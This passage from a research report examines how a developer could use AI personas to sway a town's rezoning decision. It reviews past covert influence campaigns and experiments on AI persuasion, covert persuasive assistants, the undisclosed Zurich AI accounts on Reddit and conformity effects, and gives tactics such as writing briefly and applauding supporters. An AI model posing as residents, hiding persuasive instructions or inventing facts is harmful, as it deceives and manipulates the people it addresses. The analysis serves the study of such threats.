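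NPR's result covers only the questions it asked, using one product at one time. It doesn't show how many voters asked something similar, how many noticed the source, or whether the answer affected them. A company can also exclude a network from its search results once someone has exposed it. But for the developer, this route has an advantage over advertising, because the resident who asks a chatbot about the data centre lives nearby, is interested and has chosen to read the answer.

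### Russian accounts with American city names

The Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm behind the 2016 Twitter operation, posed as local news years before chatbots could help. WHYY's *Russian influence campaign sought to exploit Americans’ trust in local news* reports that NPR found 48 of the agency's Twitter accounts with names such as @ElPasoTopNews and @MilwaukeeVoice. The agency apparently wanted to take advantage of Americans' tendency to trust local news more than national news.

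Most of what these accounts posted seems to have been real. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that the accounts tweeted heavily about the region they claimed to come from and linked to articles by real local outlets. The agency's accounts overall linked to local news five times as often as to junk news. They also linked to local news at a higher rate than politically interested Twitter users in general, for whom it made up only 1.9% of links.

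Researchers disagree about why the agency ran these accounts. The German Marshall Fund's *Twitter Release Reveals the Kremlin’s News Impersonation Game* compares them to sleeper cells, which build trust until they are needed. Warren, Ehrett and colleagues argue that sharing local news already served the agency's purpose. By choosing which real stories to pass on, they write, the agency apparently tried to make the world look more dangerous and restless to Twitter users. If they are right, the deception requires no false statements. The developer's newspaper could likewise print only accurate stories about shuttered shops and school budget cuts, and leave readers to conclude that the town needs the tax revenue.

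The accounts had more than half a million followers between them, according to the Benton Institute's *How the Kremlin Tried to Pose as American News Sites on Twitter* (2017), and more than 100 news outlets published stories containing their handles. But followers did not have to live in the cities the accounts were named after. The NYU researchers note that many of the tweets concerned Trump, Clinton or politics in general, which suggests that the accounts used a local identity to reach a national audience. A follower in Ohio is of some use to someone trying to influence a presidential election, but not to someone who wants a permit from Milwaukee's council.

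The German Marshall Fund found that most of the agency's imitation news accounts targeted Russian speakers in particular cities, including in Ukraine and Crimea, rather than Americans. One of them, @NovostiSpb, gained over 100,000 followers by posing as a news source for St Petersburg. The agency had its offices there, so its staff could presumably write about the city with few mistakes.

### Two rallies in Houston

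In May 2016 the agency used two Facebook pages to get real people to turn up outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. One page, Heart of Texas, promoted Texan secession and eventually had hundreds of thousands of followers. The Texas Tribune (2017) reproduced its advert for a rally there against the "Islamification" of Texas, at noon on 21 May. The other page, United Muslims of America, announced an event to "save Islamic knowledge" at the same place and time. That page had more than 328,000 followers, according to PolitiFact, and nearly 15,000 people saw adverts for the two events.

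The Senate Intelligence Committee's report, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*, treats the episode as an attempt to exploit America's "most divisive fault lines". The agency wanted Americans to confront each other and asked nothing of Houston's government. A modest confrontation followed. About 10 people came to protest and about 60 to oppose them, the Houston Press reported, and they clashed verbally but without violence. Nobody from Heart of Texas appeared. A lawyer for the Islamic Center said that no counter-protest had been planned.

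Organising and promoting both events cost about $200, according to Senator Richard Burr, as reported by Business Insider. That is less than $3 for each person who came, and about one person came for every 200 who saw an advert. Both ratios may overstate the agency's influence, because some of the 60 may have heard about the anti-Muslim rally from friends or the news and would have come without an advert from the second page.

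Houston may also have been one of the agency's more successful efforts. The Mueller report, which KUT (2019) quotes, found that some of its rallies "drew few (if any) participants, while others drew hundreds". The agency watched the results closely and presumably learned from them.

Ten people make a small rally, but ten more speakers would nearly double the number at the median council meeting in the Californian cities Martin and Venugopal studied. Personas can't attend meetings, but the Houston case suggests that the developer's fake neighbourhood group could recruit real residents to speak, and they would be giving their own opinions. The case is weaker evidence that such a group could change opinions, since the people who answered an advert against Islam in Texas probably disliked Islam already. The developer would need ten residents who already like the data centre or could be persuaded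 to like it.

The developer would also have to draw them from a much smaller pool. Houston has more than two million people, and both pages had followers far beyond it. At one participant per 200 people reached, an advert that every adult in a town of 10,000 saw would bring 50 people to the meeting. Some of the agency's other rallies drew nobody, and the developer's advert might do the same. An issue such as zoning also rarely stirs people as much as religion does.

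### A fake protest against a Texas factory

The closest precedent for the developer's plan is a campaign against a plant that Lynas, an Australian company, was planning in Texas in 2022. The plant would process rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electric motors and missile guidance, and China dominates the trade in them. Mandiant's *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company* (2022) reported that a network of fake accounts favourable to the Chinese government, which the security firm calls Dragonbridge, was attacking Lynas and two other companies. Mandiant judged that the aim was to help China keep its position in the market.

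The whole network had thousands of accounts on many platforms and had been active since at least 2019. For this campaign, some accounts posed as Texans worried about pollution and health. Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies* quotes Mandiant's finding that the operators posted in a public social-media group whose members were likely to be receptive. They also repeated objections by American politicians of both parties to President Biden's use of emergency powers to speed up domestic mining.

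Joining an existing group, whose members are already interested in the subject, is easier than building one, as the Russians did with Heart of Texas. But a group that welcomes a stranger's complaint about a factory probably consists of people who already object to factories, so the operators could stir them up but could change few minds.

The campaign was poorly executed. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* reports that many of the accounts gave themselves away because they had been created around the same dates, had English-sounding names followed by random characters, and posted identical inspirational quotes. Zhang (2022), in *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, traced accounts that mostly posed as Western women. They replied within days to every tweet with the hashtag #Lynas, and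 sometimes targeted people who had mentioned Mark Lynas, an environmental writer unconnected to the company. One account invited people to a protest dated three years in the past.

Zhang, a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found low engagement on every platform. The most successful post he describes had 126 likes on Facebook, and it was unclear whether those likes came from real people. But a user who discussed investments replied that they hadn't known about the pollution claims and were shocked by them, and Twitter ranked the network's posts near the top for searches such as "Lynas pollution". As with chatbots, a few posts can dominate search results when few people write about a subject.

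Nobody came out to protest, but the accounts claimed success and posted photographs of older protests in Malaysia, as Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022) reported. Someone who drives past the site every day is unlikely to believe such a claim, though an investor in Sydney might.

The plant may never open, however. *Lynas' Texas Rare Earth Plant Plan Stalled Over Wastewater Permit Issues* (SMM, 2025) reports that Lynas's chairman told shareholders in November 2025 that the plant was not expected to go ahead because the company had not resolved issues with a wastewater disposal permit. *Lynas and US DoW Sign Letter of Intent for Rare Earth Supply* (Lynas Rare Earths, March 2026) confirmed that the company and the US government had changed their agreement because of serious doubt about whether the plant would be built at Seadrift, Texas.

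The fake accounts were active in 2022 and the site was empty in 2026, so the controller probably got what it wanted, but the campaign does not appear to have been the cause. Neither Lynas's announcement nor SMM's account mentions it. The campaign did not produce a single protest, and industrial projects run into the obstacle that stopped the plant even when no Chinese campaign targets them. Complaints about pollution could conceivably have made someone at a permitting agency more cautious, but there is no evidence of it.

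Defense One's *China’s Disinformation Warriors May Be Coming for Your Company* (2022) quotes John Hultquist of Mandiant, who expected the group to improve and attributed some of its problems to language and "cross-cultural communication". Language models have since removed much of the language difficulty. A model could also have told the operators that Mark Lynas is a writer, but only if they had asked about him.

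### Replies in Georgia's race for governor

A campaign that replies to other people's posts doesn't have to gather its own audience. On 2 November 2026, the day before the election, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported a study of such replies in Georgia's race for governor. According to *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), up to one in four replies on X during periods that included the week of the debate came from accounts that the firm Cyabra classified as inauthentic. Hundreds of accounts also showed signs of coordination. The accounts attacked both candidates, and Cyabra didn't establish who ran them, where they were or why they attacked both sides.

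Cyabra sells fake-account detection, so it gains customers when the problem looks large. That doesn't prove its figures are wrong, but "inauthentic" is the firm's own label, and nobody can check it against a list of accounts known to be fake. The signs of coordination that WSB-TV mentions are accounts posting within seconds of one another and responding to the same conversations. Both would be unusual on an ordinary day, but during a televised debate thousands of real people react to the same sentence at the same moment.

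Even a fairly accurate classifier can give a misleading total. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are fake, and that a classifier catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 10% of the genuine accounts. It would flag 45 fake accounts and 95 genuine ones, so the apparent share of fakes would be 14% instead of 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. Cyabra's error rates may be much lower, but without knowing them, it is safest to treat "one in four" as the firm's estimate for the busiest periods. The figure also counts replies, not the accounts that posted them or the people who read them.

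David Low, Cyabra's marketing chief, told the station that the accounts look for inflammatory conversations between real people and join in. This would suit a local dispute, where an angry thread about the data centre may already have the attention of everyone who cares. But it's less clear that the tactic would carry over from X to a town, because a race for governor draws strangers from across the country and nobody expects to recognise the people arguing about it.

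### What an outsider has to know

The developer's main advantage is the lack of local news coverage, but the small size of local online groups also helps. In a neighbourhood group where a dozen people do most of the posting, three talkative personas would make up a fifth of the active members, compared with a negligible share on X.

The same smallness makes strangers easy to notice. Members of a town's group have met one another at school events and in the hardware shop, so they are likely to ask who a newcomer with firm views on rezoning is. Residents can also check local claims without any special skill. If a persona says that hundreds of people marched outside the courthouse on Saturday, someone in the group was probably there and can say whether it happened.

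The developer would not have many of the problems the foreign operators had. A troll farm in St Petersburg had to guess what Texans sound like, but the developer employs surveyors, lawyers and perhaps a former council member, who all know the town. Its agents could read years of council minutes and the archive of the closed newspaper. They still wouldn't know what residents never wrote down, such as which families aren't speaking to each other, and a neighbour can unintentionally test them by mentioning it.

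The developer could avoid some of this by having its personas claim weaker ties to the town. A persona who "just moved here" has an excuse for not knowing people, but also has less standing to speak for the town, and twenty newcomers who all arrive with an interest in data centres would look odd. Fake newspapers and chatbot answers don't need personal ties to residents, so they are probably safer for an outsider than two hundred invented neighbours.

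Invented residents, if they can pass as real at all, are more likely to do so in a larger community. In a village of 800 people, even one could be found out. A growing suburb of 50,000 may have no newspaper either, and its residents are used to online groups full of names they don't recognise.

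## How much AI changes people's opinions and behaviour

An AI persona that neighbours believe is a real person could spend ten minutes arguing with a resident who dislikes the data centre. Researchers have good measurements of how far such conversations move the opinions of paid participants, but they know much less about the effect of AI that conceals its purpose. The only long field experiment on such AI found a very small effect. A covert test on Reddit reported a large one, but the test was unethical and its results are hard to interpret.

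### What ten minutes of argument can do

A group led by Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has run several of the largest experiments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the group paid 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

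Across all the versions tested, participants ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the position the model argued for than the comparison group did. Those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A resident who first rated the data centre at 30 would rate it at 45 after a 15-point shift, which still counts as opposition.

Much of the effect did not require a conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved 6.9 points, and those who talked to the same model moved 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. This would help the developer, whose personas would mostly post rather than hold long private conversations, although 200 words is long for a comment in a neighbourhood group.

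### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models persuaded slightly better, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues believe were the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The group also tried post-training models for persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which reply would move a person most, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a controller whose requests the big companies refuse could get comparable results from a model that runs on a laptop.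 Getting the training data would be the difficult part. The scoring model was trained on 56,283 conversations in which researchers had measured each person's opinion before and after, and the UK AI Security Institute doesn't let the group share its transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

Simple instructions helped too. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some better-known techniques did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks people about their experiences and listens without judging.

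Personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than one point. In some versions the model knew the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts about them, such as age and party. The psychological profiles described in GoLaxy's papers may therefore be less useful for choosing arguments than the company's customers suppose, though they could still help a controller decide whom to contact.

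### The cost in accuracy

About 81% of the models' 466,769 checkable claims were accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, instructions, personalisation and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

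The false claims seem to be a by-product of having to produce so many facts. A model that has to give twenty supporting facts in ten minutes probably runs out of true ones. When the group told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In a town, false claims could be a weakness, because opponents could expose the persona by disproving any one of, say, seven false statements about local water rates and tax receipts. But someone would have to check the statements. In a later experiment by the same group, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

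### Presidents and psychedelics

The effect also depends on how firmly people hold their views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI argue for candidates in three national elections. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,000 people talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Those who got the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who got the pro-Trump model. The corresponding figure for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada and Poland in 2025, similar comparisons gave differences of 6 to 10 points.

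These figures compare two models that argued for opposing sides, so the effect of each model was smaller. In the American experiment, intended votes for Harris rose by 2.1 points during the pro-Harris conversation.

The team found a larger shift when about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier, but few had thought much about how to regulate psychedelics. A rezoning is more like the ballot measure than the presidential race, at least at first, because residents can't rely on party loyalty to form an opinion. This could make them easier for a developer to persuade, though that advantage could disappear quickly once neighbours start putting up yard signs.

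Small shifts on a rating scale can also mean very little. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), a reviewer of an earlier draft pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has barely conceded anything, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Similarly, making a firm opponent slightly less firm helps the developer only if that person then skips the meeting.

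### AI against debaters and canvassers

A developer might hire canvassers instead, since skilled humans can also change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with expert humans. People exchanged typed messages with a partner about one of ten British policies. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was human or AI, which makes these experiments closer to the persona's situation than most. The comparison group had a non-political chat with an AI.

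| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week with the issues; a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four elimination rounds among 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues; about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
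| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| Frontier AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The humans had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups, but none reliably beat the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

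This creates a problem for anyone running personas, because one that answers within a second, in 300 words with a dozen statistics, won't pass as a plumber. The developer's agents would have to write as briefly and slowly as residents do, and would lose the advantage that AI has over good human persuaders. But the developer would still have two hundred agents that each argue about as well as a coached champion debater.

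The experiments may also overstate AI's advantage over human persuaders in a small town. All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they were persuading, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to someone the listener already knows and trusts. Many of the people arguing against the data centre would be neighbours or friends whom their listeners already trust.

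### Chatbots against campaign adverts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign adverts in two experiments, in August and November 2025, involving 19,145 people and seven models. The experiments measured the share of people taking a given side, so their results aren't directly comparable with results given in points on a rating scale.

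On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The estimate comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted to match the new participants.

The comparison fairly reflects how campaigns use these formats, but participants received very different amounts of persuasive material. The typical chatbot in the August experiment wrote 614 words and answered objections, while the video lasted a minute. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never agree to a political chat.

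The effect also varied by model. In the November experiment, the average share of participants shifted was 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Instructions to use information, which had worked best in the *Science* experiments, raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A controller therefore can't assume that a published method will work with its model. It would need to test that model itself, and a town has few people to test on.

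### Getting people to act

Councils see residents' opinions in emails, petitions and comments at meetings, not as ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI try to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address and submit the form.

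In the first experiment, people who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral conversation. In the second, which tested eight persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. The average conversation took seven minutes.

The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, factual arguments about the issue were among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst way to get people to sign it. They raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the model could combine all the strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on opinion and on signing, but the second experiment compared only eight strategies, so its estimate of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a moderately negative correlation to a strong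 positive one. The results for factual arguments are better evidence that a strategy can be relatively good at changing opinions but relatively poor at getting signatures.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same holds in a town, the developer should focus less on converting opponents and more on finding residents who quite like the data centre but would not otherwise say so. Their emails would be harder to dismiss than a persona's because they would be genuine.

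The result was similar for donations. The debater study included a contest between Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

No experiment described here measured whether AI can persuade people to speak at a council meeting, which takes up an evening and means speaking in front of neighbours. Signing a form or giving up part of a bonus is easier, especially for someone already at a screen and being paid for the session.

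### How long the effects last

A rezoning can take months, so the developer needs opinions that last until the vote. Several teams went back to their participants.

| What the persuader changed | First measurement | Later measurement | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy opinions, after talking to GPT-4o | Immediately | One month | 36–42% |
| American presidential preferences | 2–3 points out of 100 | More than a month | About a third |
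| Views on immigrants' access to college aid, in the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 after five weeks | 58% |
| British policy opinions, after talking to several frontier models | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 after 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same opinions, after talking to human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 after 5–10 months | 5%, too small to distinguish from zero |

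The long follow-up shows that participants weren't just being polite to the researchers, since few people would keep that up for half a year. But 1.9 points is a small effect, and most residents would never have agreed to the conversation that produced it. The developer would do better to start shortly before the decision or keep repeating the message. Alternatively, it could get residents to act while the effect is fresh, for example by signing a petition, since their names would stay on it even if they lost interest months later.

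### Eight weeks of hidden steering

In most of these experiments, people knew, or could easily work out, that someone wanted to change their mind. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant slips arguments into ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

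Participants first used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, from August 2026, 1,106 people used a normal assistant. Another 1,422 used one with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The remaining 632 used the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

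The assistant had hidden instructions to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. When basic income fitted naturally, the assistant was to add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Someone who asked about saving for a house might have received ordinary advice followed by a remark that guaranteed payments could discourage work. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but chose their own topics.

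Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted an estimated 21 percentage points of the vote, compared with 1 point for the hidden arguments, whose margin of error includes zero.

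### Why the hidden arguments did so little

After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then gave everyone in the study an economic news story and suggestions for conversations about money, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end. Even then, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of this group's conversations. The researchers had chosen the topic because it comes up easily; by comparison, only 0.04% of all conversations were about abortion.

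The rarity of the arguments only partly explains why hidden persuasion had a smaller effect than open persuasion. Among people who received at least one argument because of the hidden instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for arguments received over twice as many, but their opinions changed no more. The researchers suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Hidden-persuasion conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in open ones.

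A side experiment supports this. The team asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Here the whole conversation was about the subject, so a persuader with a hidden aim can still change opinions if they can keep people on the topic.

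Timing also explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but some of the hidden arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. If the open effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is four times the hidden effect rather than ten. Among people whose conversations had given an opening for a basic-income argument in the last 24 hours, the hidden treatment's effect was 0.099, though people who talked about money that day may differ from the rest.

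Participants with the secretly instructed assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant tried harder to persuade users would probably change more minds but also lose more customers.

The experiment may overstate what such a company could achieve, because few people have firm views on basic income and the team paid participants to keep chatting. It may also understate it, because the instructions were deliberately mild, the team did no post-training for persuasion, and participants had consented after being warned that they might see persuasive material. The researchers cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

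This evidence applies only indirectly to the developer. An assistant has to wait until someone asks about money, whereas a persona can start a thread about the data centre at any time. But people have to read at least some of an assistant's answer to get what they came for, while they can scroll past a persona's post.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a test much closer to the developer's plan. They used AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were AI. Some posed as people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

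On ChangeMyView, users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that generic AI comments earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters. AI comments personalised using another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts, did hardly better than generic ones, at 18%. According to the draft, forum users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

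We can infer little about a town from these numbers. People who post on ChangeMyView are asking for counterarguments, and they award deltas partly out of courtesy. Nobody surveyed them later to see whether they still held the new view. The human figure also includes every quick or careless reply, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. AI personas did argue on the forum for months without being noticed, but it has a very large number of users who would not expect to know one another.

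The researchers did not ask forum users for consent, and their prompt falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and some of the invented identities could have hurt people who had lived through the experiences those accounts claimed. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the team also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

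The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The university then gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action and the team decided not to publish. Few institutions will want to approve a similar experiment soon, so people who run covert personas for money may remain the best informed about them.

### Exposure to Russian accounts in 2016

There is one good study of people reached by a real covert campaign. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, and matched their answers to posts from Russian influence accounts that had appeared in their feeds. The finding mentioned earlier, that a tiny share of users saw most of the content, comes from this study.

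Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the Russian accounts' posts as Democrats or independents did, and most of them would have voted for Trump anyway, so there was little to gain from persuading them. The posts also competed with many others. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

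Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian tweets and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. But they could not assign exposure at random, they looked at only one platform, and people may not have read the posts that appeared in their feeds. The sample could also miss a small effect. If half of 1,500 people had seen the posts, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects above about 0.14 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier answers, as the researchers did, lowers that threshold, but probably not to the hidden assistant's effect of 0.034. The study is strong evidence that Russian tweets did not transform American opinion, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

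### Why laboratory effects may be too large

Survey experiments recruit people who are willing to talk to a chatbot for money, so residents who would close the window after one message either never join the sample or drop out early. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics. People may react badly when they discover hidden persuasion, or they may be less guarded because they don't expect it.

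Paying participants also secures attention that is hard to get outside a study. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that outside a survey, people may not keep up the long, information-heavy conversations that worked best. Chen and colleagues bought adverts for a political chatbot, but the adverts led to hardly any conversations. Company figures that Velez and colleagues cite show that only about half a percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, as the midterm elections approached.

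The survey participants also heard only one side. In a town, when a persona writes that the data centre will pay for a new school, a neighbour can reply that the last developer promised a swimming pool and never built it. Neighbours can also weaken the AI's influence without better arguments, by giving people a reason to distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT changed fewer minds about economics when people thought it was politically biased. A credible accusation that a persona works for the developer could well reduce its influence more, because people would think it had lied about who was speaking.

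### Why effects in a town could be larger

Residents may know very little about the data centre, and the Massachusetts result suggests that opinions move further in such cases. If the local paper has closed, a persona could also be many residents' only source of detailed claims about tax revenue. The swimming pool gets mentioned only if somebody remembers it.

The surveys measured the effect of one or two conversations with a stranger, but AI personas could stay in a community for a year and chat about school sports between arguments. The trust this builds might make their arguments more persuasive. No experiment has tested this with AI personas, and the basic-income study found no sign that the effects of repeated arguments added up, although those arguments were very brief. Many personas could also appear to agree with one another, which would put social pressure on residents beyond the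 effect of the arguments themselves.

Models have improved since most of these experiments. The *Science* study ended in May 2025, and the frontier comparison used models from that year. A newer model might persuade better, but if its personas still have to write like busy neighbours, much of the improvement may not show in what they write.

The experiments measure the effect only on the person in the conversation. If a persona convinces a resident, they may repeat the argument in their own words to people who trust them, who would then hear it from a real neighbour. That would increase the total effect without the developer doing anything more.

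## Making a few accounts look like a majority

A single persuader can only give residents reasons, but two hundred personas can also change what residents believe their neighbours think. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden arguments from one assistant hardly moved opinions, but one assistant can't make a view seem widely held in a town.

A resident who dislikes the data centre might open the town's online group and find a dozen people in favour of it. She might conclude that they know something about the tax revenue that she doesn't and change her mind, which psychologists call informational conformity. She might keep her opinion but say she has no objection, to avoid seeming difficult, which is normative conformity. Or she might feel outnumbered and say nothing. The developer could benefit from any of these reactions, but in a secret ballot she would vote for the plan only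 if she had changed her mind.

### False votes on a news site

The best evidence that fake approval attracts real approval comes from an experiment on a website where readers vote comments up or down. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, randomly gave some comments a false up-vote and others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

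A false up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so a comment that 10% of readers would otherwise have voted up would get up-votes from about 13%. The false up-vote changed some readers' judgement and also led more of them to vote. The effect varied by topic and by whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy.

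False down-votes did not snowball in the same way, because readers corrected them. If this carries over to a town's online group, the developer would gain more by applauding its supporters than by attacking its opponents. It may not carry over, though, because voting on a comment takes a second and doesn't commit the voter to anything.

Fake approval may do less to change the behavior of the person who receives it. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from one account that looked human and another that was obviously a bot. Across 2,442 posts and comments, the awards did not make people write more. Those who won a bot's "lottery" wrote slightly less, but this could be chance because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. The result is compatible with the voting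 experiment, which measured how readers judged a comment rather than how much its writer went on to post.

### When everyone else agrees

People sometimes go along with a group that is plainly wrong. In the classic conformity experiments, everyone around the participant gave the same incorrect answer to an easy visual question, and participants gave it too in 37% of trials. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) recounts this result and describes mixed evidence on whether AI agents can exert the same pressure. In one earlier study, people treated the agents as a search tool and did not take their agreement as a sign of reliability.

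Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, found that agreement among AI agents can change people's opinions, mostly on questions of fact. They had 127 people discuss two issues with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. When all three agents disagreed with a participant about a factual statement, opinions changed faster and further than when the agents turned against the participant one by one. On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent. The developer's personas might therefore be more persuasive if they agreed that the data centre will use little water than if they agreed that farmland isn't worth keeping.

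When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their views more firmly. They also grew more confident when agents came round gradually, although some became suspicious if an agent switched sides without explaining why. A persona who says she used to oppose the data centre would need a believable reason for changing her mind.

These participants were talking to chat agents, not apparent neighbours. Agents posing as neighbours could exert more pressure, because people care more about disapproval from someone they might meet in a shop, or less, because residents can ask their real neighbours what they think.

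### Feeling outnumbered

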